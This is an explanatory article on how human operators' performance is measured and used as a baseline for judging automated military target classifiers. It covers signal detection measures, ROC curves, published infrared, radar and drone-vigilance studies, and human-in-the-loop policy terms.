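# Human Operator Performance as a Baseline for Automated Target Classification

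## How people and classifiers are scored on the same targets

Target classification is the task of deciding whether an object in a sensor image is, for example, a tank, a truck, a civilian car, a man with a rifle or a man with a rake. Soldiers, aircrew and image analysts have long done this by eye. Since the early 1980s, armies have also tested software for it, called target classifiers. People who build, buy or object to these classifiers usually describe their quality by comparing them with a person. An operator baseline is the measured performance of human operators on a target task, used as the standard for judging a classifier.

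An operator's score depends on what the operator could see, how much time they had, which question the testers asked and how the testers counted mistakes. Changing any of these raises or lowers the same people's scores, which also changes how the machine compares with them.

### From the sensor to the decision

The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed, remotely piloted aircraft. A launch and recovery crew in the region of operations gets it into the air, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*. The mission crew normally works from the continental United States over a beyond-line-of-sight link, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet. A pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, a sensor operator points the cameras and guides the weapons, and a mission intelligence coordinator joins them in the control station. The cameras cover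 infrared, shortwave infrared and daylight television, and the crew can watch each video stream separately or fuse them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* page.

A sensor operator who sees a warm shape on a road zooms in, may switch cameras, and identifies it as a truck. Someone must still establish whether it is the truck they want, and the answer may come from outside the control station. A joint terminal attack controller, who directs aircraft for troops on the ground, can send a strike request in a set format called a nine-line. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* describes a 23-year-old pilot who received a nine-line as soon as he sat down and fired his first shot less than ten minutes later. Forces News' *Reaper drone and analyst behind RAF's lethal unmanned aerial weapon* reports that in the Royal Air Force, too, several people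 share the decision to release a missile, including a data analyst.

A scored test usually covers only one part of how people identify targets, in which a single observer looks at a screen and gives an answer. Even then, the baseline may not describe any particular person. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) reviews the US Army's standard model of people looking through infrared sights, which predicts how well "an ensemble of observers" performs. A crew that talks, checks with an analyst and waits for a second look is doing a different task.

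The person and the software may also receive different data. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of a classifier that receives 14-bit imagery at 120 frames a second while the human viewer watches 8-bit video at 30 frames a second with annotations laid over it.

### Detection, recognition and identification

Finding a target can mean several things, and the Army's night-vision laboratory has spent decades distinguishing them. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables For Human Targets, Urban Operations* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) sets out four main levels of target acquisition, each harder than the one before.

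| Level | For a vehicle | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something here deserves a closer look | The same |
| Classification | Tracked or wheeled | Human or other animal |
| Recognition | Tank or personnel carrier | Carrying a long object in two hands |
| Identification | M1A2 or T80 | The object is a rifle, a rake or a shovel |

The levels require very different amounts of image detail. John Johnson worked out in the late 1950s how much an observer needs, and Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) repeat his figures in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*: one line pair (a dark stripe and a light one, just distinguishable) across the object's smallest dimension for detection, four for recognition, and eight for identification. An operator who detects nearly every target at a given range may therefore be guessing when asked to identify them. "Classification"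 is the name of a single level in this scheme, but a target classifier may give answers at any level.

Detection has the least settled definition of the four. In 2005, Self and colleagues defined it as the observer acting to look closer, such as by changing the magnification or the sensor, without assuming that the object is of military interest. In 1997, Ratches and colleagues at the same laboratory had defined the probability of detection as the probability of correctly distinguishing an object from background and noise. An observer who zooms in on a warm rock has arguably detected it under the 2005 definition but made an error under the 1997 one.

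The hierarchy also leaves out the question that matters most before a strike, whether the target is an enemy. In the definitions that Army simulations had used since about 1992, identifying a vehicle included determining which side it belonged to. The 2005 revision dropped that requirement, so observers do not confirm allegiance at any level. They can correctly identify a T-72 without knowing whose it is, since several armies own them. The gap is wider when the targets are people. Self and colleagues place the judgement of combatant or non-combatant outside the hierarchy because it requires weighing several observations together with knowledge of the situation and the rules of engagement. An operator's score for telling rifles from rakes is therefore weak evidence of how often they correctly pick out a fighter.

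### Who makes the call

Engineers use "automatic target recognition" loosely for the whole field, but in the strict sense it means that software finds and labels the target without a person, as in a missile seeker that picks its own target after launch. In aided target recognition, the software marks possible targets on the image and a person decides what they are. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) treats the two together because their algorithms are much alike. Their scoring differs because an automatic system's output is the software's own answer, while an aided system's output is the answer of a person who has already seen the software's suggestion.

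Weapons policy draws its lines by what the person does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the categories of the US directive on autonomous weapons:

- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- With a human *on the loop*, the operator monitors the weapon and can halt an engagement.
- With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

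In discussions of a classifier's accuracy, "human in the loop" has a slightly different sense. It means a person who must approve or correct the machine's output before anyone acts on it. If this person is distracted and does nothing, the action waits, whereas under a monitor it would go ahead.

US doctrine on this point is changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, describes targeting principles from April 2026 for future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring"; currently, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says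 people routinely conflate the existing terms, so a claim that a system "keeps a human in the loop" is worth checking against what the human must do.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Scoring needs an answer key, which engineers call ground truth. For vehicles at a test site, satellite-positioning units on the targets can supply it, but somebody still has to mark where each target lies in the image. *Definitions and Performance Measures* acknowledges that the resulting "truth" is closer to expert opinion. In many comparisons, people therefore serve both as the operators being tested and as the annotators who prepare the key with more time and information.

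The testers also have to define a match. A common rule accepts a report if it falls within a set distance of a real target. The testers must also decide whether to score a classifier's flag on the civilian version of a military truck as a success, as a mistake, or not at all.

Once those rules stand, every object ends up in one of four boxes. A target that the observer reports is a hit, and one that the observer passes over is a miss. A non-target that the observer reports is a false alarm, and one that the observer leaves alone is a correct rejection. Two rates then describe the performance:

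- hit rate, H = hits ÷ all targets
- false-alarm rate, F = false alarms ÷ all non-targets

Scorers can count the non-targets, which form the second denominator, in a fixed set of image cut-outs but not in open country. Field trials therefore report false alarms per square degree of view, per square kilometer, per frame or per hour. In video, a single rock can produce 30 false alarms a second unless the scorers agree to count it once. According to the same chapter, checking a claim of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometer would require ground truth for an area nearly the size of Connecticut. A false-alarm rate in percent for people cannot be compared directly with a rate per square degree for software.

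When the task is recognition or identification, with several possible labels, testers use a confusion matrix, a grid with the true type in the rows and the reported type in the columns. It shows whether an observer mistakes tanks for personnel carriers or for trucks.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Hit rate and false-alarm rate both depend on how well the observer can tell targets from non-targets and how readily the observer says "target". Signal detection theory separates these two factors, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each object gives the observer some amount of evidence, an internal impression of how target-like it is. Targets give more evidence on average, but the distributions for targets and non-targets overlap. The observer says "target" whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the response criterion.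 Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms, so moving it cannot raise hits and cut false alarms at once. That requires less overlap between the two distributions.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two spreads, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell targets from non-targets at all. The criterion has a measure of its own:

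c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The value of c is negative when an observer leans towards answering "target" and positive when they lean towards "not a target". Both formulas assume that the two distributions are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal width is often doubtful, and that d′ changes with the criterion when it fails.

If 20 of the 1,000 vehicles on a district's roads are military, the base rate, or the share of targets among all objects, is 2%. An observer, human or machine, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would correctly report 18 of the 20 military vehicles and mistakenly report 49 of the 980 civilian ones as military. Of these 67 reports, 18, or 27%, would be correct.

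This is not a weak observer. The d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* tutorial works through an observer with the same 90% hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 30%, whose d′ comes to only 1.81. What spoils the reports in the district is the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same observer would produce 450 true reports and 25 false ones, and 95% of the reports would be right. The general formula, with p for the base rate, is:

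share of reports that are right = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Press releases and test summaries often give only accuracy, the share of all answers that were correct, which doesn't distinguish missed targets from false alarms. In the district of 1,000 vehicles, our observer gets 18 targets and 931 non-targets right, an accuracy of 94.9%. An observer who answers "civilian" every time without looking at the screen misses all 20 military vehicles and scores 98%. A third observer, who finds all 20 but also puts 20 civilian vehicles on a target list, scores 98% too.

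Two equally capable observers can also have the same accuracy but differ in how readily they report a target. When targets and non-targets are equally numerous, as in many laboratory tests, accuracy is 0.5 + (H − F) ÷ 2, a formula from University of Birmingham teaching notes. Suppose an eager observer has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, while a cautious one has rates of 75% and 5%. Both score 85%, and both have a d′ of about 2.3. Out of 100 targets and 100 non-targets, the eager observer misses 5 targets and raises 25 false alarms, while the cautious one misses 25 and raises 5. In the district with its 20 military vehicles, the same rates give an accuracy of 75.4% for the eager observer and 94.6% for the cautious one, although their ability to tell targets from non-targets hasn't changed.

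Radiologists faced the same problem earlier. Stanislaw and Todorov recall a 1949 address to American radiologists about colleagues who read the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason turned out to be that they required different amounts of evidence to call an image positive. The remedy was to go through all images with a low threshold first, then re-examine the positives with a high one. Aided target recognition uses a similar procedure, in which software makes the first pass and the operator reviews what it flags.

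The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, displays every trade-off open to an observer. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lax. A useless observer's curve is the diagonal, and a better observer's curve bows further towards the top left corner. These are four points on the curve of the observer with a d′ of 2.9, under the normal, equal-width assumption and with the same 20 military vehicles among 1,000:

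| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 20 | 196 | 9% |
| 5% | 90% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1% | 73% | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

If nine in ten reports must be right, this observer will miss more than half of the military vehicles. The best row depends on the consequences of a miss and of a false report, which no measure of skill can determine.

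The area under the curve summarizes the curve as one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. It equals the chance of picking the target when one target and one non-target appear together, which is about 98% for the observer in the table. The area can also mislead, because two curves that cross can have the same area even though one observer is better where false alarms must be rare and the other is better where they can be common.

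If a classifier gives each object a score, testers trace its curve by varying the threshold. A person can also produce a curve by rating confidence on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Six grades of confidence give five points on the curve. This is the fairest way to plot the two on one chart. A person who answers only yes or no produces a single point, and testers check whether the classifier's curve passes above or below it. A classifier that gives only hard labels also produces a single point.

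Testing people involves factors that testing software does not. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists the time for each decision, the size and distance of the display, the lighting, distractions, fatigue, and whether the subjects sit in a realistic ground station or at their own computers. People also learn the peculiarities of an image set as they work through it, while software normally does not unless programmed to. Testers should give both the observers and the software the base rate in advance, because an observer who expects half the vehicles to be military will set a different criterion from one who expects one in fifty.

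### Terms for people who work with automation

A job built around automation can change an operator's hit rate, and five terms describe how.

In supervisory control, a person monitors and occasionally directs automation that does the continuous task. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* traces the idea to Thomas Sheridan, who in 1970 wrote of a shift from active to supervisory control. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection performance as a person keeps watching for rare events. It can come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion for reporting an event, and the remedy depends on the cause. Fatigue is a broader loss of alertness and capacity caused by long work, lack of sleep or the hour of the day, whether or not the task involves watching for something.

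Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, including when an operator overlooks a vehicle because the software drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output when it is right. In both cases, the operator gives the machine's output more or less weight than its hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate justify.

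### Three uses of an operator baseline

People who cite a human score do so for different purposes, and a score that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

A buyer can use the baseline as a minimum standard, to check whether the classifier does at least as well as the operators it would replace. Both must be scored on the same images and at the same level of the ladder, with false alarms counted the same way. Other standards are possible. Ratches notes that Army evaluators typically compare a classifier's ROC curve with one that they derive from the needs of the weapon system. A classifier could beat tired operators and still fall short of that curve.

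When a classifier is meant to assist an operator, the operator's performance alone is the baseline for judging the same operator's performance with the classifier. Engineers look for more than gains in accuracy. In 2011, well before today's image classifiers, Ratches judged that people were still much better than algorithms at discerning targets but too slow to use all the information they received. He thought the main benefit of aided recognition was saving time. Determining whether a human reviewer improves a classifier's accuracy requires an experiment, because their separate scores don't show how often they make the same mistakes.

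The legal comparison is about whether a weapon with automated functions would spare civilians better than people do. According to a 2018 US government white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, automated target identification, tracking, selection and engagement can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The quoted passage gives no error rates and does not specify which operators the machine would outdo, or at which task. The US directive sets no figure either. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a second white paper from 2018, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

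## Infrared and radar imagery: observers tested against algorithms

The simplest way to compare a person with a target classifier is to give both the same images. Weber (2005), in *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection*, did this with forward-looking infrared images, in which warm objects stand out from cooler ground. The images showed ground targets in natural clutter, away from towns. Human observers had graded the targets from easy to very difficult, so the grades reflect difficulty for people. Weber wanted to document where the algorithm fell short so that engineers could improve it, rather than to measure human performance.

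The algorithm detected most of the targets that the observers detected, but it produced many more false alarms than they did at every setting where its hit rate was high enough to be useful. Its confidence did not reliably indicate whether a detection was correct.

The last two faults are closely related. If warm rocks score about as high as tanks, raising the threshold discards tanks along with the rocks, and no setting gives many hits with few false alarms.

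### What the algorithm measured

Weber's algorithm was a "scale-insensitive" detector built on contrast-like features, which the Army's night-vision laboratory used as a benchmark for judging other algorithms. Der, Dwan and colleagues (2001), in *Scale-Insensitive Detection Algorithm for FLIR Imagery*, describe a detector of that name and type, probably the same one or a close relative. It works without knowing how far away the target is. For each pixel it draws a box the size of a large vehicle, 7 meters by 3, at several assumed distances, and calculates four features:

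- the brightest pixel in the box, since an engine or exhaust pipe is often hotter than anything around it
- the average brightness of the box, minus that of the ground around it
- the sharpness of the detail inside the box, minus that of the surroundings
- the variation in brightness inside the box, again compared with the surroundings

The software then expresses each feature in standard deviations from its average over the whole picture, adds the four using fixed weights, and maps the total to a value from 0 to 1. It reports the pixel with the highest value, blanks out a vehicle-sized patch around it, and repeats this until it has made the number of reports the user set beforehand.

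Two of these steps may explain what Weber found. The software measures every spot against the rest of the same picture, so the warmest rock in an empty scene can score as high as a tank in another. It also reports a fixed number of candidates, even when the scene contains no targets. Der and colleagues point out that their score, although it ranges from 0 to 1, does not estimate the probability that an object is a target. An observer who is sure that a shape is a tank relies on knowledge of tanks that applies from one picture to the next.

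Der and colleagues built the detector as a prescreener, a quick first pass whose candidates go to a slower algorithm that rejects clutter. *Automated Target Acquisition for the DEMO III Program* (Der, Chan and colleagues, 2002) describes the fuller system, designed for an unmanned ground vehicle that would assist Army scouts. That system had three more features, all based on straight edges, followed by a clutter rejector and a recognizer, and the user still decided whether an object was a target. If Weber tested only the first stage, the gap in false alarms is partly due to comparing people who did the whole task with software that did only the first part.

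His scores apply to an earlier generation of software. So does Ratches's 2011 judgment that the available aided and automatic recognition was still largely deficient against military requirements, mainly because realistic scenes are so difficult. A neural network learns its features from examples, so a result obtained with four hand-picked features cannot show how a network would compare with the same observers.

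### One observer, the best observer or a team

Weber's most useful result for setting an operator baseline is that combining the observers' answers by majority vote significantly lowered their false-alarm rate. The observers therefore had at least two scores on the same images, one for individuals and a better one for the group.

Voting works because observers make different mistakes. If three people judge an object independently, and each has a probability p of calling it a target, the probability that at least two do so is:

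3p² − 2p³

If three observers judge independently and each mistakes a particular rock for a target 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. The majority also finds 97.2% of the vehicles that each observer would spot 90% of the time. Voting should reduce false alarms even more when observers search a whole picture, because at least two of them must pick the same wrong spot.

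The formula also implies that voting improves detection of most targets but worsens it for the hardest ones. If each observer spots a well-hidden vehicle 40% of the time, a majority will spot it only 35% of the time. The formula also assumes that observers make errors independently, which is doubtful. A sun-warmed boulder about the size of a vehicle will fool several observers at once, and voting does little to correct errors they share.

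Using the best observer's score as the baseline, rather than the average, can overstate human performance because the top score partly reflects chance. Suppose ten observers each have a true hit rate of 80%. On a test with 100 targets, their scores will vary by chance, and the top score will typically be about 86%. To avoid this error, testers have to choose the best observer on one set of images and score that observer on another.

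Testers also cannot assume that the most experienced observers will give the highest baseline. In Weber's data, previous experience of such observation did not strongly predict performance. This is weak evidence, because he did not set out to study the question.

The sensible baseline is the human arrangement that the classifier would replace. If one sensor operator makes the call, the baseline is the average individual score, reported with the spread between individuals. If three analysts independently check every image, it is the score of their vote. Neither score describes a crew that talks while it works, since its members can catch each other's errors but can also persuade each other. Algorithms can vote too, so comparing many people with one algorithm partly measures the advantage of combining several judgments.

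### Why pilots and software had no common score

In 1993 the US Air Force flew an F-16 fighter with a prototype target recognizer in its infrared targeting pod. Turner (1995) reports in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* that the flight trials gave only trends and that the specific results were classified. The Air Force's Wright Laboratory then ran three recognizers from different contractors on the recorded video, but it scored them with a method unsuited to human observers.

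The obstacle was the lack of a count of non-targets. Laboratories usually tested people on still pictures with one target or none, and such pictures are easy to count. In a pilot's moving view, however, almost any vehicle-sized patch could cause a false alarm.

Engineers therefore plotted the hit rate against the average number of false alarms per report, where a report is one list of suspected targets. This let them compare three recognizers that worked at very different speeds. One reported 30 times a second, or about 150 times per kilometer of approach, and another reported once a second, or about five times per kilometer. The curve resembles an ROC curve, but d′ cannot be calculated from it.

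Turner's solution was to score the same people both ways. Twelve subjects watched the recorded infrared video on a screen the size of the F-16's display. Ten were current or former military members or engineers who knew such imagery, and two were novices. All saw samples with the real targets pointed out, then practiced with feedback.

Each clip began with ten seconds of approach. Over the next kilometer of flight, which took about five seconds, the subject touched every suspected target on the screen, starting with the one they were most sure of. A touch inside an invisible circle around a real target was a hit, and any other touch was a false alarm. The order of the touches served as the confidence score that a recognizer attaches to each report. If the first touches in 35 clips gave 30 hits and 5 false alarms, the first point on the curve was 30 hits and 0.14 false alarms per clip (5 ÷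 35). If the second touches added 25 hits and 10 false alarms, the next point was 55 hits and 0.43 false alarms per clip (15 ÷ 35).

Later in the same clip, the computer drew four squares on the scene, one after another, for two seconds each. The subject rated each square on a four-point scale from "target definitely not present" to "target definitely present". About half the squares contained a target. Turner knew how many squares were empty, so the ratings yielded a conventional ROC curve and a measure of sensitivity.

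The scores below come from two test ranges, Edwards in the dry air of California and Eglin in humid Florida. The hit rate is what subjects achieved at two false alarms per clip.

| Distance to the targets | Hit rate, Edwards | Hit rate, Eglin | Sensitivity, Edwards | Sensitivity, Eglin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 km | 82.3% | 94.9% | 2.79 | 3.45 |
| 4–5 km | 84.6% | 82.5% | 2.12 | 2.76 |
| 6–7 km | 68.0% | 60.6% | 2.27 | 2.08 |
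| 8–9 km | 54.4% | 45.1% | 1.90 | 1.36 |

At Eglin, the same people found 95% of the targets at close range and 45% at long range. A recognizer that found 70% at every distance, with the same number of false alarms, would be clearly worse than a person at 2 kilometers and clearly better at 8. The flight trials had also suggested that pilots did much worse at long range, where the recognizer seemed to excel. Any single "human hit rate" for this task would depend mostly on the mix of distances tested.

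Turner concluded that the new score was valid because it rose and fell with sensitivity. The correlation across the eight conditions was 0.89. It was 0.99 at Eglin alone but 0.62 at Edwards, which was not statistically significant with four points. Without one point, Edwards at 4–5 kilometers, the overall correlation rises to 0.99. The two measures disagree most at that point, which has the highest hit rate at Edwards and nearly the lowest sensitivity. The correlation of 0.89 is decent evidence, but weaker than it looks. Distance makes targets harder to see, which lowers scores under any method, so two measures that both fall with distance will correlate even if they differ in other respects.

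In more than half of the cases, the evidence from targets and from non-targets had unequal spread, which violates the assumption of equal spread that Stanislaw and Todorov call doubtful. Turner therefore measured sensitivity with d′e, a variant of d′ that gives equal weight to the two spreads.

Turner produced a curve for human observers that could be plotted on the same chart as the curves for the three recognizers, but he left the comparison to later work.

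### Naming the vehicle and telling it from its neighbors

Weber's and Turner's observers only had to find targets. When observers must name the vehicle, testers usually report the probability of identification, which is the share of vehicles identified correctly. In a forced-choice test, observers must pick an answer from a fixed list even when they are unsure. This removes the response criterion from the score, because nobody can decline to answer, but it gives credit for guessing. With eight vehicles on the list, blind guessing would score 12.5%.

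*Establishment of Human Performance Baseline for Image Fusion Algorithms* applies this method to software that merges the pictures from two sensors into one for a person to look at, but does not identify targets itself. One sensor covered long-wave infrared, which is mostly heat that objects give off, and the other covered short-wave infrared, which is mostly reflected light. The observers identified tracked military vehicles from the two unmerged pictures, shown side by side or in rapid alternation on one monitor. A simple fusion algorithm that superimposes the pictures served as a reference. Moyer and Howell had done the same for long-wave and mid-wave infrared.

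The baseline here is how well people perform with all the raw data and no algorithm. If they identify fewer vehicles from a fused image than from the two raw images, the fusion has removed information they could use. An equal score is harder to interpret, since the fused image may still save observers time.

Radar images bring a further difficulty, because objects that look alike to the eye may look different to the sensor. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998) tested whether operators would confuse a mobile missile launcher with a cargo truck. The study used simulated synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from radar echoes collected along the aircraft's path. Ten operators judged 1,560 images without the machine cueing supplied in some other radar trials. Each image contained zero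 to four M-548 cargo trucks, and some contained a launcher. The operators decided whether a launcher was present, rated their confidence and pointed to the launcher if they thought there was one.

The trucks had no effect on hits, false alarms, sensitivity, response bias or confidence, but the operators took longer when two or three trucks were in the picture. Heavy background clutter reduced the operators' sensitivity, as did seeing the launcher head-on or tail-on. They were slower and less confident at a resolution of 4 feet than at 2 feet.

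Operators may still be fooled by decoys. See and colleagues suggest that the truck's radar return may have been too different from the launcher's to cause confusion. The number of look-alikes in a test is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty unless someone has shown that operators have trouble telling the objects apart in that sensor's imagery.

### What a same-image comparison has to fix

A comparison first needs an answer key and a rule for matching reports to it. Der and colleagues counted a hit only if the center of the detection fell on the vehicle. In one of their examples, a detection just beside a target counted as a false alarm, although it would have led an operator to the right place. Turner's circles allowed more error from people who were tapping a five-inch picture with a pencil. Either rule is reasonable, but applying the strict one to the software and the generous one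 to the people will favor the people. Scoring can also favor observers if they report only whether a picture contains a target, because someone who mistakes a truck for the launcher in a picture containing both gets credit for a hit. The operators in the launcher test had to point to the location, which exposes such errors.

Viewing time alone can change the result. In a 1979 Army experiment that Turner recounts, Ozkaptan showed observers still pictures of terrain, with or without a tank, and told them to favor accuracy, favor speed or stay neutral. The instructions significantly affected sensitivity as well as willingness to answer, apparently because they changed how long people looked. A test that lets observers study a frozen frame for as long as they like measures what the image contains, not what a pilot could do with it at flight speed. Turner ran the video at flight speed for the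 touches, but his subjects had no aircraft to fly, and he regarded their scores as probably the best achievable in the real task. His recordings also had only about four-fifths of the cockpit display's vertical resolution. Remote crews lose image quality over the data link.

Researchers should choose observers as carefully as they choose images. Turner had twelve observers and the launcher test had ten, so few that one careless person can noticeably change the average. Weber's finding on experience suggests that job titles are a poor substitute for measuring each observer's performance. Reports should give each observer's score so that readers can see whether the algorithm beat every observer, half of them or only the weakest.

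Testers should fix the operating point, the number of false alarms at which they read off the hit rates, before anyone sees the results. Turner chose two false alarms after previewing the data, because most of the curves began to flatten there. That is a sensible point for comparing sensors but a poor guide to whether a pilot should fire. At the shortest range at Eglin there were about four targets in view, so a subject who found 95% of them with two false alarms would be wrong in roughly a third of all reports. A pilot with few missiles would need a stricter threshold, at which person and machine might rank differently. Turner also told his subjects that every scene held between one and nine targets, whereas a recognizer tuned on empty countryside would start from a different assumption.

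Finally, neither the observers nor the algorithm should have trained on the test images. Der and colleagues trained their detector on 1,225 images from a single site, Fort Hunter Liggett in California, and then tested it on images from Michigan and the Arizona desert. The desert images were much harder because in July many patches of ground looked hotter than the vehicles. They expected learning algorithms to do better with a suitable training set, but kept their detector simple partly because such algorithms often degraded severely in unfamiliar terrain. People also learn the quirks of an image set, so observers need unfamiliar test images too.

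MSTAR, a public collection of radar pictures of military vehicles, has long been the standard test for recognition algorithms. In its usual arrangement, the training pictures were taken at a depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down) of 17 degrees and the test pictures at 15. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, criticize the data set because developers know the test pictures in advance, and because researchers have used more than 50 different selections of training and test vehicles, which makes their scores hard to compare. The most serious problem is that the backgrounds are so strongly correlated that an algorithm can achieve a high recognition rate even when the vehicle is absent from the picture. Testers can check for this by blanking out the vehicles and running the classifier again. If it still names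 them correctly, its original score came partly from recognizing the background, and it would be unfair to compare that score with the performance of a person looking at the vehicle.

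## Long drone watches: vigilance and fatigue

Turner's subjects looked for targets in clips that lasted well under a minute. A drone crew may watch one building for most of a shift. Short clips cannot show how well the same people would do in their second or eighth hour of watching.

*The Watching* (2019), Gawron's review of vigilance research, describes how the problem was noticed among radar operators in the Second World War. The longer they had been on watch, the less likely they were to detect a signal. The decline was greatest for signals that were brief, faint, rare and simple. On a drone watch, a man stepping out of a house once in ten hours is a brief and rare signal, though not necessarily a faint or simple one.

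### Two hours with four simulated drones

Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested the vigilance decrement in a simulation where one person supervises four drones. The 131 subjects, psychology students about 20 years old on average, trained for an hour and then kept a two-hour watch. Software flew the aircraft along their routes. Tasks of all kinds arrived at about two a minute, a pace the researchers chose to make the work monotonous.

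Two of the tasks involved surveillance images, and each came up 60 times. In the tank task, the student saw a photograph of two to seven tanks, some friendly and some hostile, which differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. The software had drawn red boxes around the tanks it classified as hostile, and the student had 20 seconds to check the boxes and authorize or refuse the strike. In the counting task, the student counted green diamonds among other green shapes laid over a map and had 30 seconds to confirm the software's answer or choose another. The software's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% for the other 64.

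The table gives the change in accuracy since the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Minutes on watch | Tanks, reliable software | Tanks, unreliable software | Counting, reliable software | Counting, unreliable software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79* | −0.29 | −0.49* | −0.95* |
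| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37* | −0.28 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62* | −0.81* | −1.05* |
| 60–75 | −0.47* | −0.53* | −0.07 | −0.40* |
| 75–90 | −1.02* | −1.04* | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99* | 0.18 | −0.39* |
| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.28* | 0.11 |

The lasting decline in accuracy was in the tank task. With unreliable software, accuracy was steady for about 45 minutes, then lower for the next hour, falling as far as two standard deviations below its starting level. With reliable software, the decline lasted about half an hour. Counting accuracy was unsteady in the first hour and mostly recovered in the second. In standard laboratory tasks, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes, so these students stayed accurate for longer than usual.

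Some of the dips may reflect hard images or bad software recommendations rather than a loss of attention. Both groups got worse at counting in the same two quarter-hours, and both did worse on the tanks between minutes 75 and 90. Each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so a run of hard ones could lower the scores, and the software's reliability varied a little from one quarter-hour to the next. Showing half the students the images in the opposite order would separate the two explanations.

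In the last 15 minutes, accuracy returned to its starting level or slightly above. The students could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a final effort. A two-hour test that reported only the first and last 15 minutes would have shown no decline.

The researchers also recorded how often students confirmed the software's recommendation. In the tank task, agreement fell over the two hours, most steeply with the unreliable software. The researchers had expected it to rise, because they thought tired people would rely on the software more to save effort. In that task, students followed the software too often at the start and too rarely by the end, relative to how often it was right. The counting task showed no clear trend. The researchers' explanation for the fall is that judging the software's advice is an extra task, and people drop tasks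 when they are tired.

Agreement is a crude measure of reliance, because people who simply get worse at the task will agree with good software less often. Suppose someone ignores the boxes altogether and their own accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Their agreement with software that is right 86.7% of the time drops from 72% to 57%, but with software that is right 60% of the time it drops only from 56% to 52%. The students' agreement fell more steeply with the unreliable software, so their declining accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. (Following a machine's advice when it is wrong is a different problem, with experiments of its own.)

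### Threat warnings, map symbols and an empty sea of time

An earlier experiment found a decline in much less time. In *Target Acquisition with UAVS* (Gunn, Nelson and colleagues, 2002), observers watched a display for threat warnings and manually searched for a target after each warning they caught. They caught more warnings with a sensory display, where a threat looks different, than with one where they had to work out whether there was a threat. In the full version of the experiment, published in 2005, detections declined within a session of about 32 minutes. In a follow-up, participants could destroy a threat with the mouse once they spotted it, and the decline disappeared. Acting on a detection may keep people alert, although observers in the original task also had to act, by searching for a target.

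In a US Army study, *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) tested 22 soldiers in a drone crew simulator. The soldiers were not selected for being drone operators. They watched a map on a tablet and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. Each soldier did two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19, with a 15-minute break in between.

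At the slow pace, accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. At the fast pace, it averaged about 91% with no reliable change. These results are statistically fragile, because the analysis that combined both paces found no significant effect on accuracy, and the decline at the slow pace only just reached significance when Kelley and colleagues analyzed it separately. On a second day of testing, accuracy fell at the fast pace as well. Responses slowed from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds over the first 45 minutes. It is unclear which pace produced the slower responses, because it was the slow pace according to the report's text but the fast pace according to its printed averages.

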